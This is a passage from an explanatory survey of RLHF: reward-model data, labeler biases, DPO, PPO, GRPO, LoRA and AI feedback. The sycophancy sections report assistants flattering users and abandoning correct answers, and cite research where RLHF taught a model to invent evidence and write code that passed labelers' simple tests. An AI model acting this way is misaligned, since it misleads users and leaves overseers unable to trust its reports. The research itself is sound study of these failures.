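*Skywork-Reward-V2* started with 40 million existing public comparisons and focused on identifying the reliable ones. People first checked a small set carefully. Language models then labeled more pairs, with similar human-checked pairs as examples. Finally, reward models trained on the checked data screened the rest, and models relabeled many of the doubtful pairs. About 26 million comparisons remained.

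In an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting reward model, while every additional batch of checked pairs helped. About 290,000 checked pairs, 1.8% of the total, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to outscore the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters. In the final series, even a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2 on seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

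Many of the rejected labels were apparently backward. When the researchers reversed pairs from the rejected data and added them to the training set, the best model's average rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Models had labeled most of the unchecked pairs, so this result is better evidence about the quality of public datasets than about human labelers.

Giving a judge model explicit criteria also reduces the need for data. *CDRRM* (2026) gave the model a written rubric for each comparison, so it didn't have to infer the criteria from thousands of choices. The model improved as its training set grew from 1,000 to 3,000 examples, then leveled off, with no further gain at 20,000.

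### A more accurate judge can train a worse policy

All these reward-model scores measure accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, but the policy's responses keep changing during training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested reward models under these changing conditions, using creative writing. A gold model with 32 billion parameters learned from Reddit users' votes on stories. Smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned from the gold model, then chose the better of two stories at each step of a policy's training.

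Some judges wrote out their reasoning before deciding, and others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policies trained with verdict-only judges reached higher gold ratings. The gap was clearly larger than the sampling error in five settings. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so the experiment can't show that reasoning caused the gap.

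A second result avoids this complication by comparing one reasoning judge at different points in its training. An earlier version that agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time trained a better policy than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time, so choosing between them by accuracy alone would have led to a worse policy.

Training with a larger judge produced a better policy. A policy with 4 billion parameters reached a peak rating of 1,488 with a verdict-only judge of the same size, 1,549 with a judge of 8 billion parameters and 1,719 with one of 14 billion. On the scale used for chess, the 231-point gap means that the policy trained with the largest judge would win about 79% of comparisons against the one trained with the smallest. InstructGPT's preliminary experiments, by contrast, had found no benefit from a larger reward model.

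There is some reason to doubt the gold ratings. In one of the highly rated runs, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues also had another model compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, and the verdict-only policies won 42, about what chance would produce. No person judged the stories.

### Length, confidence and agreement

In Gao's experiment, the gold model's labels were correct by definition. Real labelers make mistakes, and many of those mistakes are systematic. Labelers have preferred longer text throughout this history, from the Reddit summaries to ChatGPT. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that people also noticed fewer factual errors in text written in an assertive tone.

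Labelers also like answers that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied the tendency of five AI assistants to agree with users. When a user questioned a correct answer and asked the assistant if it was sure, the assistant often apologized and abandoned the answer. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

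To test whether the labels encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 describe how the two replies differed in each of 15,000 of Anthropic's published helpfulness comparisons, for instance in truthfulness, politeness or agreement with the user. They then fitted a statistical model to predict which reply the labeler had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, but reinforcement learning can make a behavior habitual even when its advantage is small, as long as it is consistent.

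Anthropic's way of collecting the data may have made this worse, because its labelers judged replies to their own messages, so any flattery was directed at them. Labels are only part of the explanation. Sharma and colleagues found that models were already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, and that training against a reward model increased some forms of sycophancy but not others.

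Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how RLHF affects labelers' judgment. They gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers to questions about long passages, and its solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, people judged more of the answers correct, but the model was no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. The model had learned to invent supporting evidence for wrong answers, and to write incorrect programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

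Collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's responses, the standard defense against overoptimization, works when labelers can see what has gone wrong. It does not help if the policy has learned to fool the labelers, because each new batch of comparisons then rewards the deception again.

The time limit affects how widely this result applies, because people given an hour for each program would have caught more errors, at many times the cost.

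### OpenAI withdraws an update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon reported that the updated model praised bad ideas and encouraged doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked helpful but combined badly. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes press thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them, and OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

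The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations and in trials with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model based on the evaluation and trial results. The trial users' approval was weak evidence that the training had worked, because the same kind of judgment had helped to train the model.

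Thumbs-up clicks cost nothing, and ChatGPT's users could supply far more of them than any team of labelers. But a user who clicks has seen only one answer, has no instructions for judging it, and often has a personal stake in what it says.

### When a label expresses no preference

Labelers may also have no opinion to report. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies sixty years of survey research to this problem. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people answered the same political question so inconsistently from one interview to the next, months apart, that they seemed to have no settled view. They answered anyway, perhaps to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant.

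The paper sorts labels into four kinds:

- **Non-attitudes.** The labeler has no preference but has to click something, for example when rating a routine greeting.
- **Constructed preferences.** The labeler forms a view on the spot, and a different wording or order might have produced a different one.
- **Measurement artifacts.** The question fails to measure what the designers intended. "Helpful" may mean informative to one labeler, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third.
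- **Genuine preferences.** The labeler would give much the same answer on another day and to an equivalent question.

Repeating questions can expose labels of the first two kinds, but not a labeler who always takes "helpful" to mean informative, because that person answers consistently. To detect this problem, designers need to ask labelers how they understand the terms or compare how different groups use them.

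Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets of people's judgments about AI responses and harmful requests. Removing the least consistent people reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing purely random noise should have left the averages roughly unchanged, so the inconsistent people leaned in one direction.

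A reasonable reply to part of this argument is that the Bradley-Terry model already allows for people contradicting themselves on close pairs, and that a labeler who picks A three times out of four has expressed a weak preference worth learning from. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but they object that the same formula also attributes a weak preference to a labeler who has no view or was swayed by which response came first.

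The argument is strongest for questions of value, such as what counts as harmful or politically neutral. Ghafouri and colleagues say that labelers probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, as was the case for much of what InstructGPT's labelers judged. The 18.6% figure also needs careful interpretation, because removing the less consistent labelers changes the mix of people who remain. If those labelers came disproportionately from certain groups, some of the shift may reflect a real difference of opinion that removing them eliminated.

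### Extension, evidence and authority

Whether it is right to remove such labelers depends on what the labels are for. The three roles that Coyne distinguishes call for different decisions, and evidence comes in two kinds:

| Role of the labels | Whom to hire | What to ask | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' judgment | People likely to answer as the designers would | Which response better fits company policy? | As error, which the designers may overrule |
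| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | Is this answer true? | As error, which a majority vote can reduce |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | As part of the finding, to be recorded as a percentage |
| Authority over the system | A random or representative sample of the public | Should the system be able to say this? | As a dispute, to be settled by a fair procedure |

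InstructGPT uses agreement rates to describe its data. These rates make sense as a check on quality in the first two rows. In the last two, labelers can disagree because the public does, and a high agreement rate may only show that the company hired similar people.

Coyne grants that a single paid labeler has no authority over a company. A representative group might have some, as a jury does, if the company agreed in advance to be bound by its decisions. Few laboratories have explicitly made such a commitment, so in practice the company can usually overrule its labelers.

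Coyne recommends splitting the question of which response is better overall into separate questions and treating each according to its role. For example, a company could ask experts whether a medical answer is correct, trained staff whether it follows the style guide, and a sample of the public whether the topic should be off limits. This would also make some mistaken labels easier to find. When a labeler picks a flattering but false answer as better overall, nobody can tell which quality decided it. The method requires several judgments for each response, from several groups of people.

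### Better labels from the same people

For its summarization project, OpenAI trained labelers to agree with the researchers. This is the right approach when labels are meant to apply the researchers' judgment to more examples. But it doesn't correct mistakes that the researchers also make, or ensure that labelers have enough time and knowledge to check a difficult answer.

Collecting several labels per pair and taking the majority reduces random mistakes, but it can increase mistakes that most labelers share. Suppose a wrong answer is so persuasive that each labeler has only a 40% chance of recognizing that it's wrong. If three labelers judge it independently, their majority is right only 35% of the time. Extra labels also show which pairs labelers disagree on.

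Selecting pairs by agreement also changes what a reward model learns. Gooding and Mansoor compared their reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation in which 1 is a perfect match:

| Pairs used for training | Factual consistency | Relevance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| A spread of agreement | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
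| Low agreement | 0.29 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

The model trained on pairs with varying levels of agreement was best at predicting labelers' choices, but much worse than the model trained on high-agreement pairs at recognizing summaries that stuck to the facts. The sets were small, so the exact figures could easily change. But the results show why predicting labelers' choices accurately is not a sufficient goal when labelers may overlook false statements.

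The most encouraging evidence is for giving labelers better tools. *Skywork-Reward-V2* had the same people label three similar sets of pairs in different ways, then measured how much each set improved a reward model with a benchmark average of 71.0. The average rose by 0.4 when labelers saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 1.1 when they also saw a model's notes on the type of task and what a good answer should contain.

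With the full procedure, it rose by 3.2 points. Labelers then had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a model run any code. They could consult other language models but not leave the decision to them. The three sets differed in quality by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, which could account for the first gain but not the 3.2-point gain.

The full procedure presumably takes longer per comparison, so the same budget buys fewer of them. Aouad's results suggest that it is often still worthwhile for a laboratory that already has hundreds of thousands of comparisons, since even doubling that number adds little. It is less worthwhile for a laboratory with only 2,000, a size at which Gao's reward models had barely begun to learn.

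## 2023–2026: Training on comparisons with less computation

Training a policy on comparisons with PPO requires keeping four networks in memory: the policy, a frozen copy of the model it started from, the reward model and the value function. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports that this takes more than three times the memory of supervised fine-tuning, which is too much for most practitioners.

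### Slow generation and sensitive settings

PPO also needs new responses at every step. A network can train on all the tokens of a response at once, but it has to write them one at a time. A few long responses can also hold up a whole step, as *OPPO* (2025) describes. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports that writing responses took more than 95% of PPO's training time for a model with 13 billion parameters. Generating 512 responses at a time instead of 64 cut that model's training time from 60 hours to 12, but lowered its average test score from 61.7 to 61.1, probably because the policy was then learning from responses that a slightly older version of itself had written.

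PPO is sensitive to its settings too. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a 34-billion-parameter model to solve programming problems. After supervised fine-tuning, the model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. A first version of PPO reduced this to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages in each batch raised it to 38.1%, a larger batch raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy raised it to 44.4%.

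### From the best policy to a loss without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal as PPO but reaches it without reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual objective, the average reward minus a KL penalty with coefficient β. PPO searches for the best policy by trial and error, but a formula for it exists:

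$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Under the best policy, π*, each response's probability is its probability under the starting model, π₀, multiplied by a factor that grows with the response's reward and divided by *Z*(*x*) so that the probabilities add up to 1. This policy is the best because the objective equals β log *Z*(*x*) minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and π*. Since β log *Z*(*x*) does not depend on the policy, the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when the two policies are identical.

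Suppose that only three responses to a prompt are possible and that β is 1:

| Response | Original probability | Reward | Probability × e^reward | Best policy's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

Here *Z* is the sum of the fourth column, 2.79. For a real model, the sum would run over every possible text. There are about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens when the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, so nobody can compute *Z* or evaluate the formula directly.

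Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

For response C, this gives log(0.53/0.20) + log 2.79, or 0.97 + 1.03, which is the reward of 2. The unknown term, β log *Z*(*x*), remains, but it depends only on the prompt. A labeler compares responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their scores, so the term cancels. For C and B, the remaining terms are 0.97 and −0.03, which differ by 1, as the rewards do.

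The probability that a labeler prefers one response now depends only on the policy and the starting model. Training can adjust the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, just as reward-model training adjusts scores:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\Big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the labeler preferred and $y_l$ is the other. The policy also serves as the reward model. A response's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues proved that such a score can represent any Bradley-Terry reward, up to a constant for each prompt.

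### One comparison, worked through

Suppose a labeler preferred one story about the bear to another, and β is 0.1, a common value. Part of the way through training, the logarithms of the two stories' probabilities might be:

| Story | Starting model | Policy now | Change | Score (change × 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −120 | −115 | +5 | 0.5 |
| Rejected | −110 | −115 | −5 | −0.5 |

The scores differ by 1, so the policy implies a 73% chance that the labeler would choose the preferred story, and the penalty is 0.31. At the start of training, both changes were zero, so the chance was 50% and the penalty was 0.69. The loss measures the change from the starting model, which gave the rejected story a higher probability than the preferred one, whereas the policy now gives them equal probability.

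The next adjustment makes the preferred story more probable and the other less probable. As in reward-model training, its strength is proportional to the chance the model still gives to the wrong choice, here 27%. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate.

DPO needs only the policy and a frozen copy of it, with no reward model, value function or generation during training. Because the comparisons are fixed, a program can compute the frozen copy's probabilities once in advance and then unload that copy. A run resembles supervised fine-tuning on two responses at a time. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), three passes through the data took an estimated 11 hours for supervised fine-tuning and 33 hours for DPO, each on a single GPU.

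### DPO against PPO on the same comparisons

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on the Reddit comparisons from OpenAI's summarization project, using a 6-billion-parameter model. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, and PPO's beat them 57% of the time. When people compared DPO's summaries with PPO's, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, the win rates against human summaries were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

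These results depend on how well PPO worked. For dialogue, the researchers tried a publicly available PPO model but could not get it to beat an untuned base model, so they compared DPO with the best of 128 responses instead. Xu's programming results show how much poor settings can reduce PPO's performance.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* compared the two methods more broadly, training the same 13-billion-parameter model with each on five sets of comparisons and averaging the results of 11 tests. The model scored 56.8 before this training.

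| Source of the comparisons | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on StackExchange answers | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's labelers | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar, labeled by a model | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback, labeled by a model | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO every time, by an average of 0.7 points. It scored higher on coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but lower on truthfulness (2.5). A better reward model, with 70 billion parameters, raised PPO's score on UltraFeedback to 62.8. But changing the comparisons mattered far more than changing the algorithm. On UltraFeedback, DPO took nine hours, while PPO took three days plus roughly 10 hours to train the reward model. A team with a limited budget could reasonably choose DPO and accept a score about a point lower.

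Xu and colleagues found a larger gap. In dialogue, GPT-4 rated PPO's response better 42% of the time and DPO's better 30% of the time, with the rest tied. On hard programming problems from the CodeContests dataset, PPO raised the share solved from 15.2% to 22.4%, while the model trained with DPO produced no correct programs. The programming result is weaker evidence about human feedback, because the reward came from running tests, which are far more reliable than a reward model trained on labelers' choices.

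### What fixed comparisons leave out

The main objection to DPO concerns responses that appear in no comparison. The loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two compared responses' log-probabilities. If the preferred story's log-probability fell by 5 and the rejected story's by 15, the penalty would still be 0.31, although both stories had become less likely. The lost probability has to go to other texts, and the loss has no term for their quality.

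Xu and colleagues give an example with three possible responses. The starting model gives the first two a probability of 50% each and never produces the third. The only comparison favors the first over the second. The DPO loss is then as low as possible for a policy that produces the first response 10% of the time, the third 90% of the time and the second never. PPO could not produce this policy, because its KL penalty applies to the responses that the policy writes, and the penalty for the third would be infinite. Real models never give a response a probability of exactly zero, but DPO can still shift probability toward responses that the starting model rarely produces.

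The derivation of DPO is still correct. It shows that DPO and PPO share a best policy when the comparisons determine the reward for every response, but a real dataset covers a tiny fraction of possible responses. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes a proof by Song and colleagues that methods like DPO need comparisons covering the whole range of responses, while partial coverage can be enough for PPO.

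In an experiment on safety, Xu and colleagues started with a model trained on general instructions and used comparisons of responses written by other models to train it further with either DPO or PPO. The model gave safe responses 55.4% of the time after DPO and 99.5% after PPO. Fine-tuning it first on safe responses from the same dataset, which brought its outputs closer to the responses being compared, raised DPO's figure to 71.8%.

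*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) found that new responses generally help, especially when the best responses are ones the starting model rarely writes. They can help even if the reward model has learned only from the same comparisons, which means that PPO gets no extra information from people, as *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) points out. A plausible explanation for the benefit is that a reward model can often score unfamiliar responses fairly well, and PPO uses those scores to correct what the policy currently writes.

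### Repeating DPO on new responses

DPO can also train on new responses. The latest policy generates several responses to each prompt, a labeler or a reward model picks the better ones, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The trained policy then becomes the reference for the next round. Meta used DPO this way for Llama 3, with new human comparisons in each of its six rounds.

In Xu's safety experiment, one round of DPO with a reward model as judge raised the share of safe responses to 86.7%, and a second raised it to 99.7%, but the responses remained much less helpful than PPO's. In dialogue, repeating DPO narrowed PPO's lead to 36% wins against 28%. On CodeContests, repeated DPO solved only 3.2% of the problems, far fewer than the model it had started from.

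Repeated DPO saves less than ordinary DPO because it requires generating responses again and either a reward model or more labels. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that collecting comparisons during training is more expensive than using an existing set. But repeated DPO still needs no value function, and generation and training can run as separate jobs. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, places such methods between ordinary DPO and full reinforcement learning.

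### Replacing the value function with a group average

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps reinforcement learning and drops one network. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO has the policy write a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline, in place of the value function's prediction:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

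Here *A* is the advantage of response *i*, *r* is its score and *G* is the number of responses. If four stories about the bear score 1, 2, 0 and −1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.12. The advantages are 0.45, 1.34, −0.45 and −1.34, so training makes the first two stories more likely and the others less likely. The rest of the algorithm, including the clipping, is close to PPO, except that the KL penalty is in the loss instead of the reward.

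GRPO gives every token in a story the same advantage, so it cannot give extra credit to the sentence that made the story good. DeepSeek's researchers argue that a value function may not do this well either, because the reward model usually scores only the last token, which makes it hard to learn accurate predictions for earlier tokens.

GRPO saves memory but requires more generation. DeepSeek sampled 64 responses to each question, while InstructGPT's policy wrote one response per prompt in each round. Lambert notes that GRPO often needs far more responses per prompt than PPO because the advantage depends entirely on comparing them. If all the responses get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. *OR Else* (2026) similarly notes that the advantage estimate depends on the size of the group and the variety of its rewards.

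DeepSeek also used GRPO for its much larger general model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Smaller teams have had mixed results with it. *StatLLaMA* (2026), which trained a small model for statistics, abandoned GRPO as unstable and complex and got better results with DPO.

### Training a small add-on instead of the whole model

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, reduces the memory for any of these methods. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices. LoRA freezes each matrix *W* and adds the product of two narrow ones:

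$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{k}\,BA$$

Only *A* and *B* change during training. The rank *k* is their narrow dimension, and α is a fixed scaling factor. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million parameters. At rank 16, *A* and *B* together have 131,072, less than 1% as many. *Adaptive Time Series Reasoning via Segment Selection* (2026) used LoRA to train 16.5 million parameters of a model with 4 billion.

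The frozen parameters need no gradients or running averages, which take up most of the memory in ordinary training. Computation falls much less, by a third at most, because every token still requires a forward and a backward pass through the whole network.

LoRA also makes a separate reference model unnecessary. The policy is the starting model plus the add-on, so switching off the add-on leaves the starting model. Santacroce and colleagues used this method twice in PPO, to get the reference model from the policy and the reward model from the value function. They then built a version in which all four models share one network. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this version beat supervised fine-tuning and ordinary PPO with LoRA in GPT-4 evaluations, but with a 1.3-billion-parameter model it did worse than PPO with LoRA. They did not run PPO on all the parameters because it would have taken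 too much computing power, so their results don't measure how much quality is lost by using LoRA.

### Memory for a model with 8 billion parameters

The table uses the same count as for InstructGPT, 16 bytes for each parameter in training and 2 for each frozen one. Each network has 8 billion parameters, and a LoRA add-on is assumed to have 40 million.

| Method | In training | Frozen | Memory (gigabytes) |
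|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value function | Reference, reward model | 288 |
| GRPO | Policy | Reference, reward model | 160 |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 144 |
| PPO with LoRA | Two add-ons | Two networks | 33 |
| DPO with LoRA | One add-on | One network | 17 |

DPO needs half as much memory as PPO, and LoRA then reduces that by a factor of almost nine, so training fits on one small GPU instead of four large ones.

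These figures, like those for InstructGPT, leave out the memory needed for intermediate results. Intermediate results took 53 of the 71 gigabytes when Santacroce and colleagues ran their shared-network version on four samples at a time. *Human or Synthetic?* trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO and rank-16 LoRA on GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory.

### What recent open projects use

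The most fully documented open models still use reinforcement learning in addition to DPO. The Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2 (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025) and Olmo 3 (*Olmo 3*, 2025) in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and then reinforcement learning with rewards from checking answers. *WildTrace* (2026) followed the same order with Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, running DPO on eight GPUs and then GRPO with groups of eight responses. These examples come largely from one institute's models and can't show what companies with closed models do.

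*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports the GPU-hours for the final runs of Olmo 3's two Instruct models:

| Stage | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 225 | 775 |
| Reinforcement learning, updating the policy | 472 | 2,853 |
| Reinforcement learning, writing responses | 3,305 | 2,853 |

For the smaller model, reinforcement learning took 17 times as long as DPO, and most of that time was spent generating responses. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports a similar imbalance, with 1,697 GPU-hours for the main reinforcement learning stage and 327 for further pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training combined.

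DPO still involves a lot of trial and error. Olmo 3's final DPO runs took 1,947 GPU-hours in total, but the experiments leading up to them took another 65,322.

### The same number of labels

None of these methods reduces the number of comparisons needed. DPO trains on the same pairs that a reward model would, GRPO still needs a source of rewards, and LoRA changes only which parameters training adjusts. Ordinary DPO can learn only from prompts with a labeled pair, whereas PPO can train on prompts that nobody has labeled, as it did for InstructGPT.

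The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 trained on 366,700 pairs in its DPO stage, according to *mSFT* (2026). Human labels for those pairs would have cost about $477,000 at $1.30 each, the lower price in *Human or Synthetic?*. The final DPO run for the Olmo 3 model of the same size cost $450 at $2 per GPU-hour.

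## 2022–2026: Replacing human labels with labels from models

When human labels cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and the final training run costs a few hundred, the labels are the obvious place to save money. With AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons instead of a person. A program gives the model a prompt, two responses and a criterion, such as which response is more helpful, and records its choice as the label. Developers can then train a reward model or a policy on these labels as they would on human ones.

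### Sixteen principles for harmlessness

Anthropic introduced the method in December 2022 with *Constitutional AI*, which replaced only the human labels for harmlessness. A model made those 182,831 comparisons, and people made the 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness.

Anthropic started with a model trained only on the human helpfulness comparisons, which would help with almost anything, including breaking into a neighbor's wifi. The researchers gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, about a quarter of them written by people and the rest by a model. The model answered each prompt, then criticized and rewrote its answer four times, each time according to a written principle. The researchers then fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

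The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a separate model, usually a base model, judged them. For each pair, the program picked one of 16 principles at random, such as one asking which response "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The judge received a few worked examples, the conversation, the principle and the responses marked (A) and (B), then predicted the next token of the answer. The program rescaled the probabilities of A and B to add up to 100%, so 30% for A and 10% for B became a label of 75% for A.

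These percentages were fairly well calibrated, so using them as labels worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 100. When the judge reasoned first, it usually picked a winner in its reasoning and then gave that response nearly 100%. The researchers limited those labels to between 40% and 60%, because without a limit the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

Labelers found the finished model less harmful than similarly helpful models trained on human labels for harm, and it was almost never evasive. But the test favored it, because the other models had learned from labels collected in the earlier project, in which labelers had rewarded flat refusals. For the new test, Anthropic told labelers to prefer a response that explained its objections over one that dodged the question, if both were equally harmless.

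Besides saving money, the method lets Anthropic change a principle and have a model label everything again, whereas changing the instructions to human labelers means collecting new comparisons. A short list of principles is also easier to inspect than tens of thousands of choices. The researchers admit that they chose their principles in an ad hoc way, for research.

Overoptimization still occurred with AI labels. Policies that trained too long became harsh, or included stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most answers to provocative prompts. Anthropic nonetheless adopted the method for its products and, in *Claude's Constitution*, describes training its assistant Claude with it.

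### The same pairs, labeled by people and by a model

Researchers at Google made a more direct comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, whose title abbreviates reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They took pairs that people had already labeled, from OpenAI's summarization project and Anthropic's assistant, and had the largest of Google's PaLM 2 models label them again. They then trained one reward model on each set of labels and one policy against each reward model. People judged the results:

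| Test | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels preferred to supervised model | 71% | 63% | – |
| Human labels preferred to supervised model | 73% | 64% | – |
| AI labels preferred to human labels | 50% | 52% | – |
| Responses judged harmless, AI labels | – | – | 88% |
| Responses judged harmless, human labels | – | – | 76% |
| Responses judged harmless, supervised model | – | – | 64% |

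The two policies did not differ measurably on summaries or helpfulness. Both wrote longer summaries than the supervised model, and at equal length their win rates over it fell to 59% and 61%. Anthropic's human labels may again partly explain the lead on harmlessness, and a harmlessness rate does not penalize a policy for refusing too often.

PaLM 2 agreed with the human label on 78% of summary pairs. The researchers compare this with the 73% to 77% agreement that people reached in the summarization project, but the 78% covers only pairs on which the original labeler was highly confident, and those are easier. With the best prompts, the model agreed with the human label on 69% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs and 72% of its harmlessness pairs.

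The reward models trained on AI labels also predicted people's choices less accurately than those trained on human labels, at 74.2% against 79.3% for summaries and 67.8% against 76.0% for helpfulness. The policies trained with the two kinds of reward model still performed equally well. Here too, a reward model's accuracy was a poor predictor of how good the resulting policy would be.

A large judge helped but was not essential. When the researchers used a judge as small as the policy, agreement with people on summaries fell to 62.7%, but people still preferred the resulting policy to the supervised model 68% of the time.

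### The response shown first

When a model compares two responses, the order in which they appear influences its choice. The Google researchers measured this effect by presenting each pair of summaries twice, with the order reversed the second time. A model that judges only content should pick the same summary both times, which means picking the first position once and the second position once.

| Judge | Picked the same position both times | Position it favored in those cases |
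|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, large | 18% | First (94%) |
| PaLM 2, small | 21% | Second (91%) |
| PaLM 2, extra small | 56% | Second (99%) |

The smallest model gave contradictory answers on more than half the pairs when the responses were swapped. The remedy is to ask in both orders and average the two probabilities. Suppose an unbiased judge would put A one point ahead of B on the Bradley-Terry scale, giving A a 73% probability, but the actual judge adds two points to whichever response comes first. With A first, A leads by three points and gets 95%. With B first, A trails by one point and gets 27%. The average is 61%, so averaging corrects the winner but understates the preference. It also doubles the number of questions and assumes that the advantage of coming first is the same in both orders.

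Asking repeatedly can't remove a bias that doesn't depend on the order of the answers, such as judges' tendency to favor longer ones.

### Six cents or 67

The Google researchers estimated that an AI label cost about 6 cents at GPT-4's 2023 prices, and that a human label cost 67 cents. They asked the model each question twice. Each time took 830 tokens of input and 61 tokens of reasoning, and cost just under 3 cents. At those prices, labeling the summarization dataset of 92,000 pairs would cost about $5,500 with a model and $62,000 with people. These figures exclude the cost of training labelers and setting up the model.

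Some AI feedback methods take more computing because they ask for a judgment at every step of reinforcement learning. The Google researchers also tried this, replacing the reward model with a small PaLM 2 that scored each new response from 1 to 10. In 60% of comparisons, people preferred the resulting summaries to those from the policy trained on the same judge's labels. A likely reason is that a general judge, unlike a reward model, does not go out of date as the policy changes.

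A model used directly as the judge during training must assess every response the policy writes. *Features as Rewards* (2026) estimates the cost of using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro this way, with one web search per response to check facts. A run of 300 steps with 32,768 responses per step needs 9.8 million searches, which cost about $344,000 at 3.5 cents each, not including the cost of the model itself. Training a reward model on a limited number of AI labels avoids this expense.

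### What $1,000 buys

If AI labels are cheaper, comparing equal numbers of labels understates their advantage. *Human or Synthetic?* compares equal budgets instead. The researchers trained two versions of each of three open base models (Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) using supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. One version used human comparisons, and the other used synthetic comparisons generated entirely by models.

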